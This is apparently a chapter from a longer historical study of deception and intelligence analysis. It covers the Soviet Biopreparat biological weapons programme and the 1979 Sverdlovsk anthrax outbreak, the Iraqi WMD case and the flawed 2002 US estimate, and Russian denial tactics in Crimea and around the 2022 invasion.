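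Laboratories that study dangerous diseases, like data centres, are dual-use, which means they can serve both a permitted civilian purpose and a forbidden or military one. Zhukov's men at Yukhnov had to manufacture false evidence, but a state that hides weapons work in a dual-use laboratory can leave the evidence genuine and lie only about what the laboratory is for. A photograph helps an analyst choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, and a hall of fermentation tanks is about as likely in a drug factory as in a weapons plant.

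### A treaty without inspectors

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 and had destroyed its stocks by 1972. Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons worldwide, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators then removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification.

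The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. But as Zilinskas (2006) points out in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, it allows work that a government can justify as defensive. A laboratory could therefore break the treaty while looking much like one that obeyed it, and foreigners had no right to inspect it.

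Before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership had already decided to break it. At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. When the government ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it possessed no biological weapons. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013), *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty was in force but left out the first two articles. Those articles contain the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing stocks.

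Scientific ambition was one reason for the expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, wanted the country to catch up with the West in molecular biology and apparently concluded that its leaders would pay only for weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits him with saying that the Central Committee would not fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought that Ovchinnikov had done most to persuade the leadership. He may have described biology as weapons research to get it funded, in a programme that officials later disguised as civilian biology.

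Soviet leaders may also have doubted that the American programme was over. Since the mid-1960s the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. They did this without telling the rest of the government, and the messages stopped when the White House found out in 1971.

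Leitenberg thinks this American deception was very foolish but did not affect the Soviet decision, because Central Committee papers never mention the deception. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. His interviews with Soviet officials and scientists are better evidence, although few of them would have seen a double agent's reports. Zilinskas considers distrust of the American announcement an important factor, but Soviet officials could have distrusted it even without the FBI's involvement.

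### Biopreparat

Two decrees set up the new programme. A secret decree in 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which began operating in 1973 or 1974 as a civilian organisation for pharmaceutical research and production. A public decree in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, so Biopreparat could explain its new laboratories by pointing to a real national policy. The Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate directed its weapons work. Iraq also put weapons research into nominally civilian organisations in these years.

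Estimates of Biopreparat's size differ. Ken Alibek was its first deputy director for four years before he defected to the United States in 1992. In his testimony to Congress, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek (1998) recalled being responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and put the whole weapons programme at more than 60,000 people. Another estimate gives Biopreparat 50,000 people at 52 sites and the Defence Ministry 15,000 more. The two totals are close, so the disagreement is mostly about how many of these people worked for Biopreparat. Leitenberg counts only 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme, including those of the defence, health and agriculture ministries.

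These numbers depend partly on what counts as a weapons facility. Some Biopreparat sites were workshops or existed only for cover, and about 15 per cent of the work was truly civilian. The archives are closed, so nobody outside Russia can check the figures against Soviet records, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes.

The programme also included at least seven or eight plants that did other work in peacetime but were to begin mass production if a major conflict was approaching. An inspector who visited one on an ordinary day might have found no illegal activity, because the violation was largely a plan for what the plant would do later.

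### The layers of explanation

Soviet officials gave every secret activity in the programme a legend, or cover story, and Biopreparat had two. Local people and other outsiders heard the open legend, that an institute did civilian research. People who already knew too much to believe this heard the closed legend, that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only people with a special "F clearance" officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, a large virus research institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance, according to the University of Maryland slides.

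Unlike a story about ordinary medicines, the closed legend explained the guards and the secrecy as well as the work. Zilinskas gives the example of a regional official curious about a nearby institute. Its managers would tell him that the research was defensive and therefore secret, which gave him a reason to stop asking.

This legend was also nearly true of other institutes. The Soviet anti-plague system, a network of public health institutes that dealt with dangerous diseases, had a real defensive programme called Problem 5. Its scientists generally knew nothing about Ferment, the offensive programme for weapons against humans, but Ferment's managers used Problem 5 as cover. Secrecy about disease was too common in the Soviet Union to be much evidence of weapons work. The health ministry classified its research on cholera, for example, because the government did not want to admit that the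 country had the disease.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments in each institute and occasionally briefed the scientists on foreign threats. It told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same, but it never showed them any evidence. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty, but those at Biopreparat later claimed that nobody had told them.

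Igor Domaradsky, a microbiologist who moved from the anti-plague system to a senior post at Biopreparat, doubted that many people were fooled. He said that anyone who failed to understand the purpose of the work must still have had milk on his lips. Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose. Domaradsky knew the secret and may have overestimated how obvious it was to a technician with one small task. But former employees had good reason to plead ignorance once the government had admitted that the programme was illegal. Many probably guessed that the work was military without knowing whether it was for attack or defence. The legend still gave those with suspicions something to tell their neighbours.

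Officials sometimes changed the facts to make a legend more believable. In the late 1980s international rules allowed only two laboratories to keep smallpox virus, and the Soviet one was a Moscow institute with no part in weapons research. Alibek says he oversaw a plan to move this official collection to Vector, to give Vector a legitimate reason to hold the virus, and to describe the research there as vaccine development. He doubted that foreign scientists would believe the vaccine story, but the collection did later move.

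### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals. They later reported 79 intestinal cases and 17 skin infections, with 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases.

The city's response matched this explanation. Posters warned people against uninspected meat, and officials at highway checkpoints confiscated and burned it. Many of those involved may have believed what they told the public. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes that the military kept the nature of the outbreak from the local health authorities, who might otherwise have saved more people. The KGB later seized the hospital records.

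A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported an accident that autumn. A CIA report of 15 October 1979, published by the National Security Archive, already mentions a suspected biological warfare installation in the city, so Scientific American overstates a little when it writes that Western analysts had missed every clue that the Soviet Union was making such weapons. The analysts knew of the site but had no proof of what was happening inside. When they went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military base called Compound 19, and of a visit by the defence minister.

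By 1980 most American agencies believed that anthrax spores had escaped from the base. An interagency committee judged that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme there, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons material but dissented because it did not think this proved current production.

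The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was not convinced. Most of the reports were second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. Anthrax was also endemic in the region, and Soviet vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people.

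The timing of the illnesses was another problem. People kept falling ill for about six weeks, but the few human data available suggested that inhaled anthrax developed within two to six days. American analysts supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from cattle infected by the cloud. This was possible, but it meant accepting much of the Soviet account. The American government's other major accusation, that Soviet allies were using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, did not help its credibility either. Later investigations, some involving Meselson, failed to substantiate it.

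In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States at Meselson's invitation and presented their case, with autopsy data. Meselson called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it. He also kept asking to investigate in Sverdlovsk, which was closed to foreigners. The Russian government let him in after the Soviet Union collapsed.

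In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) settled how the disease had spread. They started with a list of 68 dead that the government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. They compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed survivors and relatives to learn where the victims had been in early April.

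They could place 66 patients, including some survivors, on a map. Sixty had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Contaminated meat should have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, and nothing about the meat trade would explain such a strip.

Army reservists among the victims helped to date the release. Five of the victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended reservist classes at a base inside it. The course began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded illness was on 4 April. Airport weather records showed that between these dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from early morning until evening. Sheep and cattle had also died in six villages further south, up to 50 kilometres away, all on the same line.

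Old experiments on monkeys explained the late cases. Spores could survive in the lungs for weeks, and some monkeys had fallen ill up to 90 days after inhaling them. A single release could therefore account for the whole outbreak without any contaminated meat. Russian pathologists had meanwhile published autopsy evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores.

The CIA was therefore right about the release, but some of its reasoning was wrong. Its memorandum of about 1980 had treated the army's near-exclusive handling of the outbreak as evidence of a weapons accident. Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical response.

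Russian officials continued to dispute the finding. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a former head of the 15th Directorate, said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, that there had been cases 50 kilometres away, and that an outbreak caused by a military release would have ended in two or three days. But the government's own list included five people who lived in Compound 19, the distant cases were animals, and the monkey experiments explained why people fell ill later than that. Another Russian critic objected that the wind hardly ever blew in the right direction that April. This is true, and because such winds were so rare, the investigators could be confident about the day of the release.

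Yevstigneyev also said that the victims had four different strains of anthrax, which an exploding bomb would not produce. The 1994 study did not address this point, but it also did not claim that a bomb had exploded. According to the National Security Archive, people from the programme later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter.

The map could not show why the military had the anthrax. Officials at the base admitted only to working on a vaccine. Meselson's team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram was released, an amount a defensive laboratory might have held. American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. The two sides made different assumptions about how the spores spread and infected people, so the argument over quantity did not settle the purpose of the work.

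### The defectors

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. He could explain that a network of apparently civilian institutes belonged to a single weapons programme, which satellites could not show. American officials had been accusing the Soviet Union of a major violation for most of the decade, but by the usual account the programme was ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected.

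Britain and the United States protested to Moscow in May 1990 but said they wanted to settle the matter quietly. They did not want to weaken Gorbachev, who was already losing control of the country. The public did not learn about Pasechnik until 1994, so for several years Western governments helped keep the secret from their own citizens.

Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Politburo papers show that he knew about it, although military officials were also lying to him and the rest of the leadership. A memorandum he received in May 1990 described the programme but made some false claims, including that the United States had one too.

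Soviet diplomats were not easy to fool either. When Alibek, still at Biopreparat, brought a draft reply to the Western protest to the Foreign Ministry, Deputy Minister Viktor Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." The officials who ran the programme needed Karpov to send the reply, whether or not he believed them.

Alibek's defection in 1992 gave Western governments a much more senior source than Pasechnik. He knew how the institutes fitted together and how their managers had prepared for foreign visitors. His account is strongest on Biopreparat, where he worked, but Zilinskas points out that even its senior managers lacked the clearances to know how the top leadership made decisions. Some of Alibek's historical claims are also doubtful. For example, he believes the Red Army probably used a biological weapon against German troops in 1942, a claim the University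 of Maryland slides call spurious.

### What the visits could settle

In November 1986 the Politburo discussed what to do about the biological weapons programme, because it expected a treaty on chemical weapons to bring on-site inspections. It planned to destroy the stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons, which would have been hardest to explain as medical research, and to keep the rest of the programme. The military obtained several delays, and destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. The prospect of inspections still led the leadership to give up part of its arsenal, although this also made the rest of the programme easier to disguise.

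American and British teams first visited Biopreparat sites in 1991. Alibek, then on the Soviet side, says his colleagues covered up the evidence as best they could. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* repeats a British inspector's complaint that the hosts "just sat there and lied to us". Another inspector compared Biopreparat to an egg with the weapons programme as its yolk, and said the Soviets had "hard-boiled the egg, and taken out the yolk and hidden it". The teams could see whether a building suited its declared purpose, but they could not see what the staff had removed from it or had intended to do there.

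Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In February he privately told President George Bush that the American accusations were correct, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the epidemic. By his account, he had complained to the head of the KGB, who arranged for the facility to close, but the military moved the work elsewhere. This account favours Yeltsin, who had kept silent in public for thirteen years, but production did move from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

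Yeltsin banned the programme by decree in April 1992 and promised to dismiss the officials who had run it, but never did. That September, after another defection, Britain and the United States obtained a joint statement in which Russia again admitted the violation and agreed to let visitors into its military laboratories. Visits to civilian sites between 1992 and 1994 confirmed what the two governments already believed.

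The military visits never took place. Russian negotiators insisted on agreeing definitions and detailed rules first, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas in return. The talks ended in 1996 without an agreement. Western funding secured more access than the negotiations did. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes to peaceful work, which allowed American and European staff to visit regularly and see what the scientists were doing. American officials learned the full scale of the plant at Stepnogorsk only in 1995, when Kazakhstan, which had taken it over at independence, let them in.

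### How long the secret lasted

The University of Maryland slides describe the programme as eighteen years of successful cheating. That is fair if success means that the work continued, but the secret did not last that long. American intelligence agencies suspected the Sverdlovsk base by 1979 and thought a violation there highly probable in 1980, eight years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. They took another nine years to discover the size of the programme. Independent scientists remained divided for longer, partly because they wanted stronger evidence than the agencies could show them.

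The cover lasted much longer than the one for the Krasnoyarsk radar because Biopreparat's buildings showed no visible sign of their purpose, while the radar's position revealed what it was for. An accident exposed one site, but outsiders learned only from a defector that the others belonged to the same system.

Part of the programme has stayed secret. The main military laboratories are still closed to foreign inspectors, and under Vladimir Putin Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet Union did only defensive biological work.

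## Iraq, 1981–2003: a hidden programme missed and an absent one reported

In 1990 American intelligence agencies badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. Twelve years later they reported that Iraq was rebuilding it and had biological and chemical weapons. After the invasion of 2003, American searchers found no such programmes and no significant stocks of weapons. The later mistake was a false alarm, a report of hidden activity where there is none. It grew largely out of the earlier one, because analysts who had missed a well-hidden programme were determined not to miss another.

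### After Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq had bought from France. Historians dispute how much this delayed an Iraqi bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that it gained much time, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack prompted a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraqi scientists onto a slower and harder route. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, later sped up the work because he feared an Iranian bomb, according to the Duelfer report's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004). Charles Duelfer led the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion.

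The new route was uranium enrichment, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under one per cent to around ninety. Iraqi engineers tried several methods at once but put the most effort into electromagnetic separation, in which a machine turns uranium into a beam of charged particles and bends it with a powerful magnet. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than the rest, so it bends more sharply and lands in a separate collector. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned the method as slow and expensive, and few foreign analysts expected anyone to revive it. Much of the technology was public, and Iraq could make most of the equipment itself, whereas a modern centrifuge plant would have required many suspicious purchases abroad. By 1990 Iraq had built only four experimental centrifuges, two of them with foreign help.

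Scientists did much of the programme's research at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where Iraq had its declared reactors. The main electromagnetic plant was at Tarmiya, north of the capital, and a second was under construction at Ash Sharqat. Another group worked on the weapon itself at Al Atheer. Estimates usually put the programme's technical staff at more than 7,000 and its cost at several billion dollars.

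The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, inspected Tuwaitha regularly. In practice, its inspectors went only where a government had reported nuclear material. Tarmiya was an undeclared site, meaning that Iraq had not reported it although an agreement required it to. Iraq's records at Tuwaitha could therefore appear to be in order while the most important work went on elsewhere.

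In November 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American agencies judged that it probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, published in 2005 under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, who led the presidential commission, says the agencies chose this date because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. According to the Duelfer report, Iraq was within a few years of a weapon by January 1991. The two dates are fairly close, but the agencies had missed most of the programme and taken their failure to find it as a sign that it was small.

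### How inspectors found it

After Iraq's defeat in early 1991, the UN Security Council made Iraq's right to export oil depend on eliminating its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The IAEA took charge of nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the other weapons. Their inspectors could visit places that Iraq had not declared.

Saddam expected sanctions to end soon and a few concessions to satisfy the inspectors. His government declared parts of its missile and chemical programmes but none of its biological or nuclear weapons work. His son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the military industries, ordered officials to collect the incriminating nuclear documents and equipment and move them to hiding places.

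Defectors had told American intelligence about the enrichment work, and in June 1991 inspectors went looking for the equipment. On 28 June a team reached a military site near Fallujah as trucks were driving away with parts of the electromagnetic machines. Iraqi soldiers fired into the air, but the inspectors managed to photograph the trucks. Iraq soon admitted to large enrichment programmes, though it still played down the centrifuges. In September another team searching a Baghdad office building found papers on weapons work. When the team refused to give them back, the Iraqis kept it surrounded in the car park for four days.

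Moving the equipment made it easier to find, because a magnet weighing many tonnes is more conspicuous on a truck than inside a building. The Iraqis had less warning and bulkier things to hide than the Soviet officials at Biopreparat, who had been able to clear up before their visitors came that year.

### Weapons destroyed without records

The thoroughness of the inspections alarmed Saddam. In July 1991 he ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons and related materials before inspectors found them. Only a handful of senior officials knew of the decision, and they did not properly document what they destroyed. Iraq therefore could not prove that it no longer had the weapons.

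Iraq kept its biological programme hidden for another four years, using an elaborate cover story for its main production plant at Al Hakam. In 1995 UNSCOM confronted the government with evidence of suspicious imports, and Kamel defected to Jordan that August. Iraq then admitted that it had made 30,165 litres of biological agents and had armed bombs and missile warheads with them. Before the war, American analysts had thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres.

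Iraq also released a large number of documents it had hidden and gave a fuller account of its centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that Iraq cooperated more on nuclear matters from then on. At the time, the documents mainly confirmed that Iraq had lied for four years, and inspectors wondered what else it was hiding.

Kamel told his interviewers that the old chemical and biological material no longer existed and that the programmes were moribund. He was well placed to know, because Saddam had ordered him to destroy the material. But the public heard that he had described continuing programmes, and American analysts paid little attention to what he had actually said. Jervis (2011), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, finds both mysterious. Kamel could have been lying, but his information about Iraq's past programmes had proved valuable, so analysts needed a reason to disregard the rest.

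### The 2002 estimate

Inspectors left Iraq in 1998, after Saddam had prevented them from doing their work. American agencies had depended heavily on them and had little to replace them with. By 2001 the CIA had only a handful of Iraqi informants, and none of those it ran itself was reporting on the weapons programmes. In December 2000 the agencies still judged that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards rebuilding its nuclear programme. Most of them had changed their minds by October 2002, when they issued a national intelligence estimate (a formal joint judgement) on Iraq's weapons.

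The table sets their main conclusions beside what the Iraq Survey Group found, as the WMD Commission summarises both.

| Programme | October 2002 estimate | Main basis | Findings after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Under reconstruction, with a weapon unlikely before 2007 to 2009 | Purchases of aluminium tubes | Programme ended in 1991 |
| Biological | Weapons in hand and mobile units making more | One informant, code-named Curveball | Stocks destroyed in 1991 and 1992, no mobile units |
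| Chemical | Production renewed, with probably up to 500 tonnes in stock | Past use, unexplained old stocks and ambiguous activity at suspect sites | No substantial stocks or credible sign of production after 1991 |

The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed.

In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for the rotors of centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

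The tubes could have worked in centrifuges, but not very well. Tests at Oak Ridge, one of the department's laboratories, indicated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines with rotors of this width to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and no country trying to develop a bomb had ever operated so many.

Army specialists judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which strengthened the CIA's case, but they did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. A CIA officer proposed obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts also took the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the purchase was important, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27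 for a tube with looser specifications.

When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, Army analysts called this "a poorly disguised cover story". But an Iraqi official would have given that answer whether it was true or false, so it was no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. The secrecy of the purchase was no evidence either, because sanctions also forbade Iraq to import such tubes for ordinary rockets, so it had reason to use intermediaries in either case. The WMD Commission criticised analysts for counting both confirming and contradictory facts as support for the CIA's theory.

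Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer, told German intelligence an invented story about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001, although the Germans let only one American meet him. Overhead photographs appeared to contradict one of his central claims, but analysts dismissed them as a product of Iraqi deception. In a memorandum, the CIA reasoned that years of "fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that the laboratories were well hidden.

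The Americans used their knowledge of Iraqi deception to explain why they could see no weapons programme, much as German analysts in 1944 had used their knowledge of Soviet deception to explain away the real build-up near Rogachev.

### Why Iraq acted as if it were hiding something

If Iraq had no weapons, its conduct needs explaining. Its officials obstructed inspectors, removed records by the back door as inspectors came in at the front, and rarely admitted anything until confronted with proof. They continued to do this after 1991 even though the sanctions were doing Iraq great harm and only a clean report would end them.

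The best-known explanation is that Saddam was bluffing Iran. According to the National Security Archive (2013), he told an FBI interviewer in captivity that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing. The Duelfer report largely accepts this account. Senior Iraqis considered Iran their main enemy in the region, and Saddam feared that full inspections would reveal how weak he was. He compared an inspection to a blow on the wrist that disables the whole arm. He therefore needed to convince the Security Council that he had disarmed without convincing Tehran.

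One difficulty with the view that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran is that Iraq kept denying that it had the weapons. In December 2002 it gave the UN a 12,000-page declaration that it had no current programmes. The bluff could work only if Iran disbelieved these denials. A former minister told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam never spoke openly of bluffing, and attributed this to Saddam's ego. Jervis also finds the policy hard to understand, since Iran was not eager for a fight and an unfinished nuclear programme would hardly have deterred it. Saddam may well have meant to bluff, but after his capture he would also have preferred to be remembered as having fooled Iran rather than as having lost control of events.

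The regime's concern for its own security could also explain its secrecy, even without a live weapons programme. Saddam feared that unrestricted inspections would help the United States find and kill him. His officials saw any private meeting between a scientist and a foreigner as a threat, so they resisted the interviews that might have cleared them. Fearing lawsuits, they also avoided documenting the use of chemical weapons against Iran.

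Poor records and frightened subordinates explain much of the rest. Saddam's officials taped high-level meetings almost obsessively, but his orders were often not written down, and few people knew about the destruction of 1991. Some scientists could not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared what he would do if he found out. According to the Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD*, subordinates also sent him glowing reports about weapons projects, so even Saddam was never quite sure of the truth. When he told his generals in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, they were surprised, and some still did not believe him.

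These explanations are compatible, and each fits different behaviour. The bluff might account for Saddam's reluctance to settle the question. Fear and bad records account better for particular incidents, such as a refused interview or a missing batch of anthrax. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that Saddam also greatly overestimated the CIA's spying ability. He may therefore have assumed that Washington already knew he had nothing.

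### What concealment could and could not prove

Analysts had good evidence that Iraq was hiding things, but they were too quick to assume that it was hiding weapons. An official who keeps an inspector out of a building may be hiding a weapon, papers from a programme that ended years ago, an illegal shipment of ordinary rocket parts, the president's whereabouts, or the fact that the building is empty.

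Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, made this mistake at the UN in February 2003. He quoted an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up, and presented it as proof of obstruction. A later Pentagon study concluded that he had misread the order, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. As Jervis points out, such orders could have been meant to show that Iraq had abandoned its programmes. An army getting rid of its last traces of nerve gas would sound much the same whether it meant to comply or to deceive.

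To distinguish these possibilities, analysts needed signs that only an active weapons programme would produce. Mobile units handling deadly germs, for example, should have had safety measures, but nobody had reported any. American intelligence also made a major effort to question Iraqi scientists around the world, with negative results. The scientists might have been lying or might not have known about the programmes, but Jervis argues that the estimate should have discussed these results and said which explanation it relied on. A long and well-directed search that finds nothing should make an analyst at least a little less confident that a programme exists.

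The agencies never seriously considered that there might be nothing to find. In twelve years they produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions. The intelligence officer responsible for the region told the WMD Commission that this idea would have been very hard to publish even as a devil's advocate exercise. The CIA's 2006 review, quoted in beSpacific's *National Security Archive FOIA Request Surfaces WMD Document*, blamed the agency's analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

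Whether Iraq deceived the United States depends on why it behaved as it did. If Saddam was bluffing Iran, American analysts believed a deception that wasn't meant for them. If he was protecting himself and his officials were covering up their own failings, Iraq was practising denial, and the Americans wrongly inferred that it was hiding an arsenal.

### How far the analysts were to blame

Jervis offers the best defence of the analysts. Saddam had used chemical weapons successfully, had hidden large programmes before and still had money, technicians and smuggling networks. Obstructing inspectors kept the sanctions in place, and he had no obvious reason to do it unless he was hiding active programmes. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also thought he had them. Nobody, inside or outside government, suggested an explanation close to the truth, and Jervis doubts that anyone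 would have believed it.

He concludes that the most reasonable judgement in 2002 was that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stockpile of chemical and perhaps biological weapons. He does not think a responsible analyst could have concluded that the programmes had ended. In his view the evidence was good enough for a civil suit but not for a criminal conviction, and the agencies wrote as if it met the criminal standard. They also failed to see that their conclusions rested far more on Saddam's past than on new reports. Analysts treated weak reports as supporting one another, but the reports seemed credible mainly because analysts already expected Iraq to have weapons.

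The WMD Commission accepts part of this defence. It does not blame analysts for starting from the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons, or for failing to discover a secret that only a few Iraqis knew. But it criticises them for coming to treat that hypothesis as a presumption and requiring proof that Iraq did not have weapons. It also thinks they could have come much closer to the truth.

On the nuclear question the commission has the better argument, because a more accurate judgement was within reach. The facts about the tubes were available, and the Department of Energy had published the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket in August 2001. The State Department's intelligence bureau found no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. Even the Department of Energy, however, agreed with the majority that Iraq was doing so, because of other evidence that the commission found very thin.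 Jervis himself thinks the estimate would probably have been close to the State Department's view if a different CIA analyst had examined the tubes first.

His defence is more convincing for chemical and biological weapons, because Iraq had made them in quantity and could not account for them all. Agreement among foreign services supports it less than it seems to, because they did not all judge independently. American and British intelligence had relied heavily on UNSCOM, and German intelligence supplied Curveball's reports.

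The commission found no evidence for the common belief that the Bush administration pressured the agencies into their conclusions, and Jervis also doubts that pressure was the main cause. He notes that the agencies resisted strong pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. But politics did affect what the public read. The version of the estimate released before the war turned qualified judgements into flat statements and left out dissents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

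Politics may also explain why the American and British agencies made no reassessment after inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and produced new evidence. The inspectors found nothing at a supposedly important biological weapons site, and they saw the aluminium tubes in use as rocket parts. An analyst reassessing the evidence could still have argued that the inspectors had looked in the wrong places, because some of the leads they received remained unchecked. Jervis suspects that analysts had stopped examining the evidence closely because they could see that their governments had already decided on war.

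## Crimea and Ukraine, 2014–2026: deception under constant surveillance

The American agencies that misjudged Iraq had lost most of their sources inside the country. By contrast, information about the war between Russia and Ukraine is plentiful, because commercial satellites photograph the front, drones hover over it, and soldiers post videos of themselves. The two sides have still surprised each other several times since 2014, although many officers and researchers have concluded that an army can no longer hide a large operation. The victim could usually see some of the forces involved but misjudged what they were for.

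### Unmarked troops in Crimea

On 27 February 2014 armed men in Russian uniforms without insignia seized key sites in Crimea, a Ukrainian region where Russia leased a naval base. The day before, President Vladimir Putin had ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. According to *A Little Masquerade*, the build-up along the border diverted Ukrainian attention from Crimea and put troops in position for the later fighting in eastern Ukraine. Putin said the men in Crimea were local defence forces and that such uniforms were on sale almost anywhere. His foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called reports of Russian involvement "complete nonsense" and said Russian soldiers were still in their bases.

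Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March, nineteen days after the seizure and almost without fighting. Its denials probably gained it little of that time. President Barack Obama was already speaking publicly of Russian military movements inside Ukraine on 28 February. The Ukrainian government hesitated mainly because it was weak. The previous president had fled less than a week before the seizure, and the acting defence minister told his colleagues that he had only about 5,000 troops ready for combat. If he sent them to Crimea, he could not use them against the much larger Russian force exercising across the border. That force was a real threat, so it could restrain Kyiv even if everyone there understood its purpose. The denials may have had more effect abroad, where they gave governments that feared a confrontation a reason to wait. The United States and the European Union did not impose sanctions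 on Russian officials until 17 March, but they might have taken as long without the denials.

Putin later admitted that Russian soldiers had taken part. *A Little Masquerade* argues that Russia now relied less on physically hiding its forces than on being able to deny responsibility for them. In eastern Ukraine, supposed aid convoys drew journalists to some border crossings while military equipment went through others. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in July 2014, Russian media blamed a Ukrainian fighter, a Ukrainian missile, mechanical failure and an American plot. These stories contradicted one another, but that hardly matters in ambiguity-increasing deception. Russia's denials became harder to maintain as its soldiers uploaded photographs of themselves in Ukraine.

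### The invasion that several governments doubted

In the spring of 2021 Russia assembled about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, then announced that their exercises were over. It began another build-up that autumn. Commercial satellite companies published pictures of the camps. By 18 February 2022 American officials estimated the force at 169,000 to 190,000, including Russian-backed separatists.

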